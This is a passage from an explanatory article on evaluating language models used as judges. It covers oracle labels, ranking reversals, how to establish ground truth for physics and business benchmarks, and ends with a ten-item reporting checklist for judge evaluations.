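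The limit applies to open-weight judges that approach the oracle's accuracy. Suppose an evaluator uses the oracle's verdicts in place of some true labels to estimate how accurately a candidate judge chooses between two verdicts. Once the candidate is as accurate as the oracle, the oracle can replace at most half of the true labels needed for that estimate. The oracle's verdicts save the most labels when the candidate is clearly less accurate, which is also when the evaluator least needs a precise estimate.

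Without correction, an oracle that is less accurate than the candidates can reverse their ranking, because every item that a candidate gets right and the oracle gets wrong counts as a disagreement. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens if the items have only two possible verdicts and every candidate is right wherever the oracle is. Real candidates rarely meet that second condition, so a partly scrambled ranking is more likely. The researchers found such a ranking when Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten best models on that test.

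### What can serve as ground truth?

A program, a verified answer or a specified panel of people can supply ground truth, but each needs checking. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from experts who had already solved them. Many answers were formulas, which can be written in several equivalent ways. The researchers considered using a model to judge whether two formulas matched an unnecessary source of error, so they added numerical values to the problems to let the answers be compared as numbers.

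At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several more problems than it had. The researchers consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra had been right in all of those cases. Graded against the corrected solutions, it solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers also found that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, so they changed the grading to allow for the different choices.

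*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports similar errors in leading physics benchmarks, where regrading by experts exposed broken evaluations. A faulty answer key lowers the best models' scores the most, because a model loses credit only on questions it answered correctly. As open-weight models improve, errors in the key will therefore make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

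A strong model is useful for finding suspicious labels, but an expert should decide whether to change them, or the model becomes the oracle again. Checking only the items on which a model disagrees with the key favours that model, because corrections can raise its score but never lower it. This bias is small when answers are numbers that are hard to guess, as in *TheoPhysEval*. It is larger with pass/fail labels, where a model can easily match a wrong label, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of items on which the model and the key agree.

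When neither a program nor a verified answer can serve as the ground truth, people have to supply it, and a different panel may give different results. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group would have produced different numbers. It also notes that adding newer models is harder once the original experts are unavailable. The experts and crowdworkers who rated the SummEval summaries differed so much that calling the standard "human judgment" would have been meaningless. The evaluator needs to say who the raters were, what instructions they received and how they resolved disagreements.

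Labels from a model calibrated to match people are still a model's labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 sets of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper states that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. This lets readers weigh the figures properly, which they could not do if the paper had called all 54 labels "ground truth".

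### A minimum reporting checklist

Fiedler and Norman et al. each propose a list of checks for model judges. The checklist combines the main points of both lists with a few from the other studies. Its final item follows from the three-judge example.

1. Give the judge's exact version, the dates of the test and the full prompt, including any reference answer.
2. Say where the labels came from, how many there are and whether a model produced any of them. Human raters should not see the judges' verdicts before they give their own.
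3. Report Cohen's kappa next to raw agreement, and say how the calculation treats ties and unreadable replies.
4. Test the judge on at least two sets of items, one with human preferences and one with objectively correct answers. At least one should resemble the intended task.
5. For pairwise judging, show each pair in both orders and report the position bias. Repeat the verdicts at least three times at temperature 0, with stored replies switched off. Norman and colleagues treat a repeatability above 0.95 as reassuring only if the position bias is below 0.10.
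6. Report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, separately for each model under comparison.
7. State whether the scores are raw or corrected. For corrected scores, name the method, the number of labels and the model whose outputs people labelled.
8. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of uncertainty they cover. When comparing two models on the same questions, keep each question's two results together in the calculation.
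9. If the judge can barely tell right from wrong, or does so much better for one model than for another, weaken the claim instead of choosing the correction with the most convenient result.
10. When several judges vote, label a random sample of the items on which they all agree, and report how often they were all wrong.
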